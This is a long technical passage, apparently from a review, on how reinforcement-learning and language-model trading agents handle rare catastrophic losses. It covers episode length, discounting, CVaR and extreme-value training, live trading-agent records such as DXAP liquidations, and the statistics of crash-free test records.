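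Failure is easy to study in the robot and game experiments because it is frequent and obvious. An untrained robot falls in almost every episode, and the fall ends the episode and lowers the score. If a market crashes once in 2,500 days, only about one 40-day trading episode in 63 contains a crash. If clipping or an early cutoff hides the loss, the training score goes up and the learning curve doesn't show the failure. The experiments are good evidence that agents respond to time limits, clipping and forgetting in the ways theory predicts. They provide little evidence about how often this happens when failure is rare and doesn't lower the score.

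The danger penalty depends most heavily on failures being frequent and having visible warnings. Lipton and colleagues assume that catastrophes lie several steps away from safe states. In their example, a parked car can't be underwater a second later. But a market can jump that far overnight, so an agent that has sold an option may be one step from a catastrophic loss every day. For an insurance seller, ε is then close to 1, and the guarantee allows a loss of up to λ per step.

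A short price history makes this worse. Suppose a record of 5,500 trading days contains two crashes, and the fear radius is five days. Only ten days count as dangerous, but they supply half of the second network's training examples. The network could memorise those ten days. If it can't tell them apart from other days on which the agent held the same position, it will estimate the danger at about 50% whenever the agent holds that position, while the true share is 0.2%. The agent then faces a penalty of λ/2 on every day it sells insurance, whether the premium is generous or far too small. Whether the agent sells would then depend on the designer's choice of λ rather than on anything the network has learned about crashes.

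## Experiments with agents that bet, hedge and trade in simulated markets

In a simulated market, an agent can choose how much to risk, and its losses can compound. The simplest example is the coin game, where betting everything on each toss gives the highest average wealth but ruins nearly every player.

### Agents trained on the coin game

In the 2025 journal version of their paper on the game, Baumann and colleagues used PPO with its default settings to train an agent for 100,000 episodes. They then ran the agent 100 times, each time for 1,000 tosses with a starting wealth of 100. They trained a second agent the same way, except that its reward was the change in the logarithm of its wealth.

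| Reward in training | Median final wealth | Average final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in the logarithm of wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |

The first agent's median wealth shrank by about 1.3% a toss, the same rate as if it had always staked about 69% of its wealth. Staking that much is less risky than staking everything, but it still ruins a typical account.

The first agent seems to have failed even at its own objective because its average came from only 100 runs. When Baumann and colleagues ran it a million times, its average rose to about 48,010, three times the second agent's. The agent met a few extremely lucky runs during its 100,000 training episodes and so learned to value large stakes, but a test of 100 runs is unlikely to include one. Even a million runs may be far too few, since the true average after 1,000 tosses at a constant stake of 69% would be about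 5 × 10¹⁶.

A small test usually overstates an insurance seller's returns, because the rare results are losses. If one run in 1,000 ends in ruin, there is a 90% chance that 100 test runs will include no ruin.

The logarithmic reward prevented ruin but did not produce the best stake. A constant stake of 10% would give a median of about 5,400 and an average of about 14,700, close to the second agent's results. The best constant stake, 25%, would give a median of nearly 50,000. Results also varied between training runs, and some agents with logarithmic rewards got stuck at a stake of zero. These agents still ended up much better off than the typical agent trained on profit.

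### Learning the transformation from data

A designer can choose the logarithm for the coin game because the game's rules are known. In a 2026 tutorial, Baumann and colleagues describe three remedies for when the rules are unknown. The first is to learn a suitable transformation from the agent's own results.

The program records how the size of the rewards changes with wealth, then looks for a transformation that makes the fluctuations the same size at every level of wealth. If v(x) is the variance of the rewards at wealth x, the transformation is the integral of 1/√v(x). In the coin game, the wins and losses at a given stake are proportional to wealth, so √v(x) is proportional to x and the integral is a logarithm. If the fluctuations do not depend on wealth, the integral is a straight line and the agent's preferences stay the same.

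PPO learned a winning policy in the coin game with this method. Baumann and colleagues also report better results on Cart-Pole and on a simulated robot arm. The method fits the transformation to a complete series of returns, so it suits algorithms that learn only after an episode ends. In more complex tasks, the right transformation may also depend on the agent's situation and actions.

The method can't infer a loss that is missing from the data. Suppose an insurance seller always sells one contract at a time and its record contains no claims. Its rewards stay the same size as its wealth grows, so the fitted transformation barely changes them.

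### Adding the growth rate to the objective

The second remedy leaves the rewards alone and adds a term to the agent's objective. Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, maximise

(1 − λ) × expected discounted return + λ × long-run growth rate

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. The agent can't observe the long-run growth rate, so the program estimates it from the last N rewards. It adds them up, takes the Nth root of the size of the sum, and restores the plus or minus sign.

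With λ = 1, an agent learned a winning strategy in the coin game. Sheng and Baumann also tested the method on Cart-Pole and on Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, with 100 test episodes for each setting. The method beat ordinary multi-step learning at every value of λ above zero in Lunar Lander and at most of them in Cart-Pole. Both the median and average scores rose.

The root makes this estimate unsuitable for rare large losses. For the trade that earns 1 with probability 99% and loses 200 with probability 1%, with N = 5, five gains give an estimate of 5^(1/5), or 1.38. Four gains and one loss give −196^(1/5), or −2.87. The average estimate is about +1.17, although the trade loses 1.01 a step on average. An agent trained with λ = 1 would therefore prefer this trade to staying out of the market.

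Sheng and Baumann largely avoid the problem because they use a smaller λ, which gives the growth term a low weight. At γ = 0.99, the combined value of the trade is positive only if λ is above about 0.99. Their tests do not include a rare large loss, so they can't show whether an agent would find other ways to exploit the estimate.

### Repeating the bet within an episode

The third remedy changes the episode length and keeps ordinary profit as the reward. In *Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts*, Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis (2026) tested it in two betting games.

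In the first game, the agent chooses between a safe action that multiplies its wealth by 1.2 and a risky one that either doubles it or halves it. The probability of halving, p, is fixed for each agent. An agent that maximises average wealth should switch to the safe action when p reaches 0.53, but one that maximises typical growth should switch at 0.37. At p = 0.45, the risky action multiplies wealth by 1.325 on average, but its typical growth factor is only about 1.07 per round.

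Verbruggen and colleagues trained 40 DQN agents for each setting, each for 10,000 episodes with γ = 0.9. When an episode contained a single decision, the agents switched close to 0.53. With repeated decisions, the switching point moved quickly towards 0.37.

In the second game, which is closer to investing, the agent starts with 10 and chooses what share of its wealth to put into a portfolio that triples with probability p and otherwise loses 80%. The program applies that share in each of M rounds, and the reward is the final wealth minus the starting wealth. Verbruggen and colleagues set M to 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 and trained 20 agents for 100,000 episodes each on every combination of M and p. They used an actor-critic method, in which one network chooses the share and another estimates how much wealth to expect.

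Average wealth is highest if the agent invests nothing when p is below 0.29 and everything when p is above it. The Kelly criterion instead recommends a share of 1.75p − 0.5, within the limits of 0 and 1. The two rules can give very different answers:

| Probability that the portfolio triples | Share that maximises the average | Kelly share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 37.5% |
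| 0.7 | 100% | 72.5% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 100% |

With one round per episode, the agents came close to the all-or-nothing rule. As the number of rounds, M, increased, their choices moved towards the Kelly share, and they matched it well even with fairly few rounds. Verbruggen and colleagues also trained single agents on randomly varying values of p. Their choices shifted towards the Kelly share too, but these agents needed more training and longer episodes, and their learning was harder to stabilise.

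### Why longer episodes made the agents cautious

This result seems to contradict the earlier calculation that staking everything maximises average wealth at every episode length. The calculation also holds for the portfolio game, because average wealth there grows fastest when the agent invests everything, however large M is. So the agents must have departed from the objective in their training program.

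The explanation offered by Verbruggen and colleagues is that typical results dominate what an agent experiences over a long series of bets. The case with p = 0.5 and 20 rounds shows how strong this effect can be:

| Share invested | Average final wealth | Median final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | about 121,000 | 0.06 |
| 37.5% | about 580 | 76 |

Runs with at least 19 wins account for 64% of the average in the first row, but they occur only about once in 50,000 attempts. An agent that always invested everything would see about two such runs in 100,000 training episodes. The training method also limits how far a single result can change the network, however large that result. The agent therefore learns mainly from the common outcomes, which favour a smaller stake.

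In the first game, the program's limit on large learning errors may add to the effect. As calculated for error clipping, such a limit pulls an estimate away from the average and towards more common outcomes. The limit matters little when wealth is close to 1, but more once repeated bets have increased it. Verbruggen and colleagues do not compare agents with and without the limit.

The first game also tests the agent's horizon less directly than it appears to. In the published pseudocode, the learning target includes an estimate of future value after every bet, even the last one in the episode. Repeating the bet therefore changes which levels of wealth the agent experiences, but not how far ahead its target reaches. The portfolio game avoids this problem because its reward covers all M rounds and its target includes no such estimate.

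Learning from typical results is dangerous for an insurance seller if episodes are short. At the earlier crash rate of once in 2,500 trading days, the typical one-year episode contains only gains. Episodes must last about 1,730 trading days, or nearly seven years, before half of them contain a crash. With shorter episodes, an agent that learned from typical results would keep selling insurance even if its simulator produced crashes at the right rate.

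Longer episodes can therefore help even when they leave the best policy for the average unchanged, because an event that is rare in short episodes becomes common in longer ones. This helps with large losses only when learning is imperfect, since an agent that estimated the average accurately would still stake everything in the portfolio game. The treatment of discounting is also an open question, according to the tutorial by Baumann and colleagues.

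### What CVaR can and cannot correct

Hedging experiments usually give rare losses more weight by training the agent to improve the average of its worst outcomes (CVaR) instead of the average of all its outcomes.

This does not help if the return omits the loss. An agent that sells the sixty-step insurance contract in a thirty-step episode receives +1 every time, so the average of its worst 5% of episodes is also +1.

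CVaR gives partial protection if the return includes some of the loss. The leveraged bet from the bankruptcy calculations has a 5% chance of losing 500 in an account of 100. With the floor at zero, its average looks positive, but its recorded CVaR for the worst 5% is −100. An agent that maximizes only CVaR would refuse the bet. However, bets half and twice the size have the same recorded CVaR, although their true CVaRs are −250 and −1,000. An agent that balances CVaR against average profit could therefore still choose the largest bet.

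Even if the return includes every loss, CVaR is hard to estimate because it uses only a small part of the data. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (Davar, Godin and Garrido, 2024) gives an example with 2,000 simulated results, where the average of the worst 0.2% depends on only four of them. If the next 2,000 results include a much larger loss, the estimate can shift sharply and change the direction of the agent's next update.

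In their options study, Chen and colleagues found that agents beat the textbook hedge less reliably when trained to focus on rarer outcomes. Agents that minimised the average loss in the worst 5% of episodes beat it in all five training runs. Three others were trained to limit the loss that only 1% of episodes exceed, and by that measure they ranged from 0.6 points worse than the textbook hedge to 2.0 points better. The method represents each distribution of returns with 99 numbers, only one of which describes the worst 1%.

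### Extrapolating from moderately large losses

Davar and colleagues make the estimate more stable by using losses that are large but not extreme. Their method, called peaks over threshold, comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that describes the far tails of distributions. It has three steps:

1. Choose a threshold u, and record how far each larger loss exceeds it.
2. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to these excesses. It has a scale σ, which sets the typical size of an excess, and a shape ξ, which sets how slowly very large losses become rare.
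3. Use the fitted curve to calculate the average loss further out in the tail.

If s is the share of losses above the threshold divided by the share in the tail of interest, the estimate is

CVaR ≈ u + σ/(1 − ξ) × [1 + (sξ − 1)/ξ], where sξ stands for s to the power ξ

Suppose 10% of 2,000 losses exceed a threshold of 10, and the designer wants the average of the worst 0.2%. Then s = 50, and the fit uses the 200 losses above the threshold instead of only the four worst. With σ = 5 and ξ = 0.4, the estimate is about 97. With ξ = 0.6 it is about 220, so an error in the shape parameter can more than double the estimate.

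A high threshold leaves few losses from which to estimate the Pareto curve, while a low one includes moderate losses that the curve may not fit well. The program tests 20 thresholds, from the 79th to the 98th percentile of losses, and chooses among those that give an acceptable fit. If none does, it uses the ordinary average of the worst results.

Davar and colleagues first tested the method on a problem with a known solution. The agent adjusted one number that controlled the scale of its losses, and the researchers trained it 50 times for each of three tail shapes. The new method approached the best setting faster than ordinary CVaR estimation for all three shapes, with the greatest advantage for the heaviest tail. The problem suited the method unusually well because the simulated losses followed a generalised Pareto distribution exactly.

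In the second, more realistic test, a bank has sold a call option with 26 weeks to run and adjusts its hedge once a week. It trades the stock to keep the hedge neutral to small price moves, and can also buy short-dated options to offset the sold option's gamma, the rate at which its exposure changes as the stock moves. Those short-dated options are expensive in this market, so the agent has to decide what share of the gamma to offset.

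Davar and colleagues found the best share, about 60%, by simulating a million price paths for each of several values. They compared the two learning methods using 1,000 or 10,000 paths per update. The objective was the average shortfall in the worst 0.1% of outcomes, so with 1,000 paths the ordinary estimate depended on only one or two results. Across 100 training runs, the extreme-value method came closer to the best share with both sample sizes, and its advantage was larger with 1,000 paths. Neither method reached the best share exactly, because both estimates are biased in finite samples.

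### Extreme-value training with a neural network

This first version works only for simple policies, because the program changes each parameter slightly and reruns the simulation. A neural network with thousands of parameters would need thousands of extra simulations for every update. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, published in October 2026, avoids this by calculating the effect of all parameters together, with the threshold held fixed during each calculation.

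The paper applies the method to an agent that has sold a call option with a strike of 140 on a stock that starts at 100. The option lasts 63 trading days, and the stock makes a large jump, usually upwards, about once every ten years on average. Most episodes therefore end without a payout, but an upward jump can produce a large one. Two networks trained on the same paths with the same borrowing limits, one using the ordinary CVaR estimate and the other using the extreme-value estimate, both for the worst 0.1% of outcomes.

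| Hedging error | Ordinary CVaR training | Extreme-value training |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 100,000 general paths | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| 95th percentile over general paths | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| Average over 3,000 extreme paths | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| 95th percentile over extreme paths | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Largest error over extreme paths | 114.27 | 84.36 |

Positive errors are losses, and the extreme paths are those with an option payout among the largest 0.1%. An improvement of 7.46 on one path in 1,000 changes the overall average by less than 0.01, so the agents can look almost identical in the general test. The advantage on extreme paths persisted with anywhere from 50,000 to 400,000 training paths. In this range, more paths did not steadily improve either agent, so a larger training set could not replace the extreme-value estimate.

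In a separate comparison of training speed, the extreme-value method reduced the tail loss faster and more consistently over roughly the first 15 passes through the data. After about 20 passes, the two methods had similar tail losses. Part of the extreme-value method's benefit is therefore faster learning, and its final policy is not always better.

The method needs moderately large losses that resemble the catastrophic ones. An insurance seller may have none on record, because its account can rise steadily until the first claim, and past premiums don't indicate how large that claim will be. A floor on the account also causes problems, because losses pile up at the floor and make larger ones look impossible. The method makes better use of recorded losses, but the simulator still has to generate those losses at their full size.

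### Training on smooth prices or on real ones

The options study by Chen and colleagues, published in November 2026, isolates the effect of training data by comparing agents that differ only in the market where they trained. Their results on prices from 2018 to 2023 are below. Tail loss is the average loss in the worst 5% of episodes, relative to delta hedging. Tilt is the agent's average bet on the direction of the market, and a negative tilt means the agent gains when prices fall.

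| Training market | Average tilt | Tail loss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator with constant volatility | +0.5 | 1.0% larger |
| The same simulator, given the test period's volatility | +0.1 | No change |
| Simulator with changing volatility | −4.3 | 1.1% smaller |
| Real prices, with options valued by a standard formula | −2.8 | 1.9% smaller |
| Real prices and real option prices | −6.1 | 3.3% smaller |

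Each row averages three training runs. With all five runs of the agent trained on fully real data, its improvement is 3.1%.

The agent trained on real data hedged about 95% of its clients' exposure on average and left the rest as a bet on falling prices. It made this bet mainly when the clients' options would lose money in a rising market, by buying less stock than a full hedge required. The bet grew after prices had fallen.

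This protected the desk in falling markets but made its results worse in rising ones:

| Market during the episode | Tail result with delta hedging | Tail result with the agent | Change in tail loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volatile and falling | −201.9 | −184.0 | 8.9% smaller |
| Calm and falling | −67.6 | −64.6 | 4.4% smaller |
| Calm and rising | −50.9 | −54.7 | 7.4% larger |
| Volatile and rising | −122.5 | −134.6 | 9.9% larger |

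The agent gave up an average of 0.65 points per episode in return for smaller losses in a crash, which Chen and colleagues compare to an insurance premium. It also traded about 3% less than the textbook hedge, but this saved only 0.16 points per episode, far too little to explain the improvement.

A constant bet on falling prices, with the same average size as the agent's, would have achieved about half of the improvement. The rest came from adjusting the bet to the clients' positions and the market. The agent also did better than six simple hedging rules whose settings Chen and colleagues had chosen on the training data. The best of these rules improved the tail result by 1.3 points, compared with 2.5 for the agent.

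These comparisons show that training data can change how an agent responds to large losses even when the reward stays the same. They are weaker evidence that the agent learned a general defence against crashes. It may have learned to bet on falling prices, which suited the test period. The wider confidence interval for its overall improvement also includes zero.

### Penalties and growing positions in currency trading

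The simulator in *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (Saidd, 2026) models a form of account failure directly by closing positions when the account no longer has enough margin, the money a broker requires as security for leveraged trades. It also charges for trading and overnight borrowing. The reward has 11 separate parts, so a designer can remove some and see how training changes.

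On euro–dollar prices, adding more penalties did not consistently improve results. With all 11 parts, the agent earned 57.09% over the training data, with a Sharpe ratio (average return relative to volatility) of 0.765. Agents that could increase existing positions had smaller drawdowns (falls from the account's previous peak) than agents that could not.

These results cover only the training data, which matters especially for martingale scaling, one of the strategies Saidd tested. A martingale trader increases the stake after a loss to try to recover it. For example, a trader might bet 1 on a fair coin, double the stake after every loss, and stop after a win or ten losses in a row. Each sequence gains 1 with probability 1,023/1,024 and otherwise loses 1,023. The average profit is zero, but there is a 91% chance that none of 100 sequences ends in a loss.

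A small drawdown on training data is therefore weak evidence that a strategy is safe. The October 2026 hedging paper limits borrowing to stop its agents from taking ever larger positions after losses. Saidd's forced liquidations make the simulated account more realistic, but only a test on new prices could show whether the penalties or the growing positions reduce the risk of account failure.

### An experiment on how trading episodes end

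Verbruggen and colleagues vary the number of bets in an episode but measure how much the agent stakes, not its largest losses. The hedging experiments measure large losses but keep episode length fixed. To test directly whether short episodes hide rare large losses from an agent, an experiment would vary episode length and measure large losses in a market where the agent can choose to sell insurance.

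The sixty-step contract would be a suitable starting point. One group of agents would train without discounting in episodes of different lengths, and another would train in long episodes with different values of γ. A third group would make the leveraged bet from the bankruptcy calculations, with different rules for an empty account. The calculations predict what each group should learn:

| Setting in training | Value | Predicted choice |
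|---|---|---|
| Episode length, γ = 1 | 30 or 252 steps | Sell |
| Episode length, γ = 1 | 2,520 steps | Stop selling |
| γ, long episodes | 0.99 | Sell |
| γ, long episodes | 0.999 | Stop selling |
| Bankruptcy, γ = 0.99 | Full debt recorded, then termination | Refuse the bet |
| Bankruptcy, γ = 0.99 | Loss capped at the account, then a free refill | Take the bet |

The predictions for episode length assume that the agent can't observe how much time is left and that its rewards include only cash payments. Repeating the test with open contracts marked to market in the rewards would show how much of the problem this change removes.

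Every agent should train for the same number of steps, because agents with longer episodes would otherwise receive more data. They should start from the same range of accounts and positions. After training, all agents would trade in the same test market for ten simulated years, with every debt recorded and no new money after ruin. The main results would be the number of contracts sold, the share of accounts ruined and the average loss in the worst 5% of accounts.

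An experiment needs about 2,300 simulated accounts per setting to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% ruin rate from a 2% rate at the 5% significance level. Those accounts should be spread over many separately trained agents, because thousands of tests of one agent can't show how much results vary between training runs. The experiment also needs a version in which the premium is profitable. Otherwise, an agent that learned never to trade would appear to have solved the problem.

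Comparing each agent with the calculated best policy for its training market would separate two causes of ruin. If the agent sells where the best policy is to sell, the training return hides the loss. If it sells where the best policy is to stop, the return includes enough of the loss, but the agent has failed to learn from it, perhaps because it has seen too few claims or forgotten them.

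## Records of trading agents on live markets and the length of the test

Live records are the evidence closest to trading with real money, but they can't show whether short training episodes hide losses. Most of the agents with public records are language models that trade by following written instructions. Nobody trained them on trading profit, so they couldn't have learned to ignore late losses because of resets or discounting. Their records can still help show how much a test of a given length can detect and how an account's rules affect its losses.

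### Two fleets and 205 liquidations

The largest record is in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), in which Barton, Constantakis and colleagues tracked two groups of agents on their own laboratory's systems. The first group, DX Terminal Pro, had 3,505 accounts, which traded users' real money in 12 joke cryptocurrencies for 21 days in February and March 2026. The second, DXAP, had between 500 and 599 agents and ran for 69 days from June to August, mostly with simulated money at live prices. The paper calls this a six-month record, but the two periods cover only 90 days, with a gap of nearly three months between them.

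DXAP's agents traded perpetual futures, contracts that follow an asset's price, never expire and allow borrowing. Each position has its own margin, and the system liquidates the position once losses use up nearly all of that margin. At a leverage of 5, the position is five times as large as its margin, so a price move of roughly 20% against the agent triggers liquidation.

Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six groups by how much prices had fluctuated in the 24 hours before the agent opened each position. Median leverage was 5.0 in every group.

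| Group | Typical hourly price move | Median position | Share liquidated | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calmest | 0.31% | $3,500 | 0.7% | −0.11% |
| Second | 0.49% | $4,000 | 2.2% | −0.34% |
| Third | 0.70% | $5,000 | 4.6% | −0.45% |
| Fourth | 0.94% | $5,140 | 3.9% | −0.49% |
| Fifth | 1.22% | $5,405 | 3.6% | −0.55% |
| Wildest | 1.75% | $5,000 | 4.3% | −0.98% |

If hourly moves are independent, a standard deviation of 0.31% an hour amounts to about 1.5% a day, so a 20% move is 13 daily standard deviations. In a market with a standard deviation of 1.75% an hour, a 20% move is only 2.3 daily standard deviations, so the same leverage is far more dangerous there.

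Only 205 positions (3.2%) ended in liquidation, but they account for 74% of gross losses, which a sample that happened to miss them would leave out. Trend-following agents whose owners had set the trading frequency to its maximum accounted for about 11% of positions but 128 of the liquidations. Trend-following agents with a lower frequency setting had no liquidations in 411 positions.

Leverage depended mainly on the owners' settings. Each step up on a risk slider added 0.425 to leverage, and lasting differences between agents explained 60% of the variation. Asking the model to think about the danger didn't help. In 45% of cases the agent stated how far the price was from liquidation before it opened a position, but this didn't change the size it chose. Of those positions, 5.8% ended in liquidation, compared with 1.2% of the others, apparently because agents tended to mention the distance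 when they were trading aggressively.

Barton and colleagues recalculated the results with an automatic exit at a loss of 2% or a gain of 4%. This improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points per position, but the agents would still have lost money. About 60% of the improvement came from preventing liquidations.

The simulated accounts understate these losses because every order filled at the current price, borrowing was free, and failing positions stayed open about twice as long as the real exchange would have allowed. However, an account could absorb several liquidations, since a $5,000 position at a leverage of 5 ties up $1,000, a tenth of DXAP's starting balance.

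The laboratory now plans to train models by reinforcement learning on alternative continuations of its recorded trading decisions. The length of each continuation will set the episode length, and the designers will have to value any position still open at the end. Barton and colleagues warn that statistics on closed positions alone leave out half of the positions' histories.

### Contests that last a few weeks

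*When Agents Trade* (2025) introduced Agent Market Arena, a platform on which language-model agents trade stocks and cryptocurrencies at live prices. The paper found that agents ranged from aggressive to conservative depending on their design, and that the choice of underlying model mattered less. On 11 May 2026 the platform began hosting a contest in trading Tesla shares and Bitcoin. Rashid, Hong and colleagues (2026) report the results of their own entry in *Fin-Analyst at FinMMEval 2026 Task 3*. For Tesla, eight language-model specialists read news, company filings and other data, and a ninth model call combined their verdicts. For Bitcoin, the entry used a simple vote between three fixed rules.

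By 4 June, the Tesla agent had gained 2.0% and the Bitcoin agent 6.4%, which put the Bitcoin agent first on the interim leaderboard. By late June, the Tesla agent had gained 13.5% and finished first, while the Bitcoin agent had lost 5.3% and dropped to 13th. Rashid and colleagues treat this reversal as their main live result and warn against drawing conclusions from any single date.

In a longer test on past prices, covering about nine months, the Tesla system gained 25.6%, less than the 37.9% from holding the shares and the 41.7% from a strategy that chose its trades at random.

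Rankings also shifted often in LiveMACE (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a 30-day test on live prices in April and May 2026. Five language models traded six cryptocurrencies and 17 US stocks from simulated $10,000 accounts, making a decision every four hours. In four versions of the agents, with different tools and instructions, pairs of models swapped places in the return ranking between 19 and 29 times.

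LiveMACE's accounts cannot reset, so a loss reduces what the agent can invest for the rest of the test. A test of ruin needs this rule, but the market was too calm that month to put agents at risk of ruin. Among agents with explicit trading rules, each account's largest fall from its peak was between 4.3% and 5.7%. The returns also didn't show which agents had taken forbidden risks. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both gained about 5.7%, although GPT-5.4 passed 68% of the checks on hard rules and DeepSeek-V3.2 passed 88%. GPT-5.4 often broke the limit on holding a single asset because it miscalculated how large its position would be after the trade.

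Tests on past prices are often short as well. Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems*, found that most cover six to twelve months of a single market regime, such as a steady rise. One system, FinMem, was originally reported to have gained 23% on Microsoft shares, but it lost 22% in a later test with a slightly different test period and trading costs.

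Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, reviewed 18 studies. Of the ten that used real prices and gave complete dates, eight had no continuous test as long as a year. Of the 14 studies for which separate results for different market regimes were applicable, four reported them according to the review's text and six according to its table. FLAG-Trader, which trains a language model by reinforcement learning, is in neither count, and Xu and colleagues found no information on trading costs in its paper. Its published test was therefore poorly suited to detecting whether training had taught the agent to ignore rare losses.

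### Option trading in one-day episodes

Options are a better test of rare large losses than shares because their payoffs are more uneven. *LiveOption* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on options trading. The system can run on live data, but the published results come from replaying 2025 market data. In one task the models trade options that expire the same day, and in another they place bets around company earnings announcements. Eight models each traded 102 same-day sessions and between 90 and 96 earnings events.

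Every model's median return was negative in both tasks, and in the same-day task the models lost money in 54 to 76 of the 102 sessions. There were 38 very large gains and only five very large losses. The agents mainly bought options, which lose value as expiry approaches, so they tended to lose often and occasionally gain a lot, the opposite of an insurance seller's pattern. GPT-OSS-120B had a median of −3.2% per same-day session but an average of +0.14%, because of ten exceptional sessions. A short test would probably miss such sessions and make an option buyer look worse than it is, just as it makes an option seller look better. In the same-day task, though, realistic trading costs eliminated every positive average.

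Luo and colleagues score each session independently. Like Gym4ReaL's fixed stake, this can hide the ruin of an account that carries its balance from one session to the next. An agent that gains 10% in each of 19 sessions and loses everything in the 20th has an average return of +4.5% per session, but such an account would be empty.

In a further experiment, three models traded without seeing their own portfolios. Their average return in the same-day task rose, though not statistically significantly, while their average maximum drawdown rose from 4.4% to 12.4%. Some published trading environments leave the account balance out of the agent's inputs by default, and reporting only returns would hide the effect of this omission on risk.

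### Models that declined to borrow

Language models don't always take large risks when they can. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (not the Wang of the straddle study), tested them on past US prices from the rising market of 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. In one experiment, three models could trade nine stocks and index funds in a margin account that allowed positions of up to twice their capital. The instructions stated this limit, but no model borrowed. Positions averaged 47% of the account, and the highest figure in any run, 125%, came from price moves between decisions.

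This makes it unlikely that DXAP's leverage reflects a general tendency of language models to take risks. The owners' settings are a better explanation. But Wang's agents couldn't sell options, so they couldn't collect a steady premium in exchange for the risk of a rare large loss. They were cautious, but they didn't show good judgement in the crash. In the main experiment, with 56 stocks, agents held 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak in February 2020, 14% at its low in March and 42% at the end of June, by which time most of the recovery was over.

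### The limits of a crash-free record

The earlier calculations on training data started from a known crash rate and gave the probability of a record with no crash. A tester who has such a record must instead estimate the unknown crash rate from it.

If a crash has probability p each day, independently of other days, the chance of n days without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is about 3/n.

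| Crash-free record | Trading days | Upper bound on daily crash probability | Equivalent to one crash every | Largest claim for which the record rules out a losing trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two months | 42 | 6.9% | 15 days | 13 daily premiums |
| One year | 252 | 1.2% | 85 days | 83 daily premiums |
| Ten years | 2,520 | 0.12% | 842 days | 840 daily premiums |

The last column applies the bound to a seller who collects one premium a day. After n days without a claim, the record rules out a losing trade only if a claim would cost less than about n/3 premiums, a third of what the seller has collected. Most insurance sellers fail this test, because a claim typically costs far more than that. A record must cover 30 years without a crash to rule out crashes more frequent than once a decade.

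Adding accounts barely helps if they trade in the same market at the same time. DX Terminal Pro's 3,505 accounts produced over 73,000 account-days in three weeks, but these covered only 21 days on which a market-wide crash could happen, so the upper bound on the daily probability of a crash is 13%. Barton and colleagues found that treating positions as independent makes their confidence intervals about 2.5 times too narrow, since positions opened on the same day share the same price moves.

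The risk is greater than the table suggests because volatility clusters, meaning that large price moves tend to follow other large moves. In 2020 the main S&P 500 fund lost a third of its value over 23 trading days. Suppose crash days come in groups of three but still average one in 2,500. A group then arrives only once in 7,500 days, and the chance of a crash-free decade rises from 36% to 71%. The upper bound on the share of crash days triples, to about 0.36% after ten quiet years. The losses also come close together, so a seller has no time to rebuild the account between them.

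A record from a quiet period also mainly reflects quiet conditions. In DXAP's calmest group, 0.7% of positions ended in liquidation, less than a quarter of the overall rate. A tester who had seen only that group could have measured its rate accurately and still badly underestimated liquidations over the rest of the summer.

### The Sharpe ratio of an insurance seller

The Sharpe ratio is the average return above a risk-free investment divided by the standard deviation of those returns, usually scaled to a year. An insurance seller's record before the first claim understates the risk and overstates the return.

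Take a seller who earns 0.02% of the account a day above the risk-free rate, with ordinary daily fluctuations of 0.1%. Once in 2,500 days on average, a claim takes 60% of the account. The premiums add up to about 5% a year and the expected claims to about 6%, so the trade loses roughly 1% a year. The Sharpe ratio looks like this:

| Record | Typical Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| One year without a claim | 3.2 |
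| Ten years without a claim | 3.2 |
| One year with a claim on the last day | −0.9 |
| Ten years with one claim | −0.05 |
| True long-run value | −0.05 |

About nine in ten one-year records contain no claim, and these would show a ratio near 3.2, which most investors would consider excellent. The usual 95% confidence interval is about 1.2 to 5.2 after one such year and narrows to between 2.5 and 3.8 after ten claim-free years. A longer record without claims therefore increases confidence in a wrong estimate. Resampling the recorded days doesn't correct this, because none of them contains a claim.

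The ratio also does not depend on the size of the position. If the seller doubles the position, the premium and the ordinary fluctuations both double, so the ratio before the first claim is still 3.2. But a claim would now cost 120% of the account and leave the seller in debt.

Even for ordinary trading without hidden claims, the Sharpe ratio is very uncertain over short windows, with a standard error of roughly one divided by the square root of the number of years. The winning Tesla agent had a ratio of 4.10 over 33 trading days. If that is an annualised figure from daily returns, its 95% interval runs from about −1.4 to 9.6. Across 26 of Wang's test runs, each about a year long, the interval was typically 3.9 units wide, which matches the formula. Nguyen and Pham note ratios of 5.60 to 8.21 for a system called TradingAgents, from three months in which the shares it traded were rising. These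 systems traded only shares, so their ratios are not a sign of hidden insurance selling, but they are too uncertain to separate skill from a favourable few weeks.

### Four ways to improve the test

Testers can lengthen the test window, test agents in several market regimes, insert crashes, or keep ruined accounts closed. Each method has different drawbacks and misses different problems.

| Change to the test | Main cost | What it cannot reveal |
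|---|---|---|
| Longer live window | Years of waiting | Crashes rarer than about three per window |
| Several past market regimes | More runs, and models may remember the period | How often each regime will occur |
| Inserted crashes | Someone must choose their size, timing and effect on trading | How likely such a crash is |
| Accounts that stay closed after ruin | Many accounts, since each ruin ends a record | Ruin that has not yet happened |

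A longer live test is the only one of the four that adds new market history. It is also the slowest, and the agent may be obsolete before the result is useful. Replaying past prices is much faster, but language models may have read about them. When Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved in 2022, without giving it any data, its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, compared with 0.25 for moves after the end of its training data. The model didn't appear to use this memory when it traded, but another might, and a crash that an agent remembers is a poor test of how it would handle an unexpected one.

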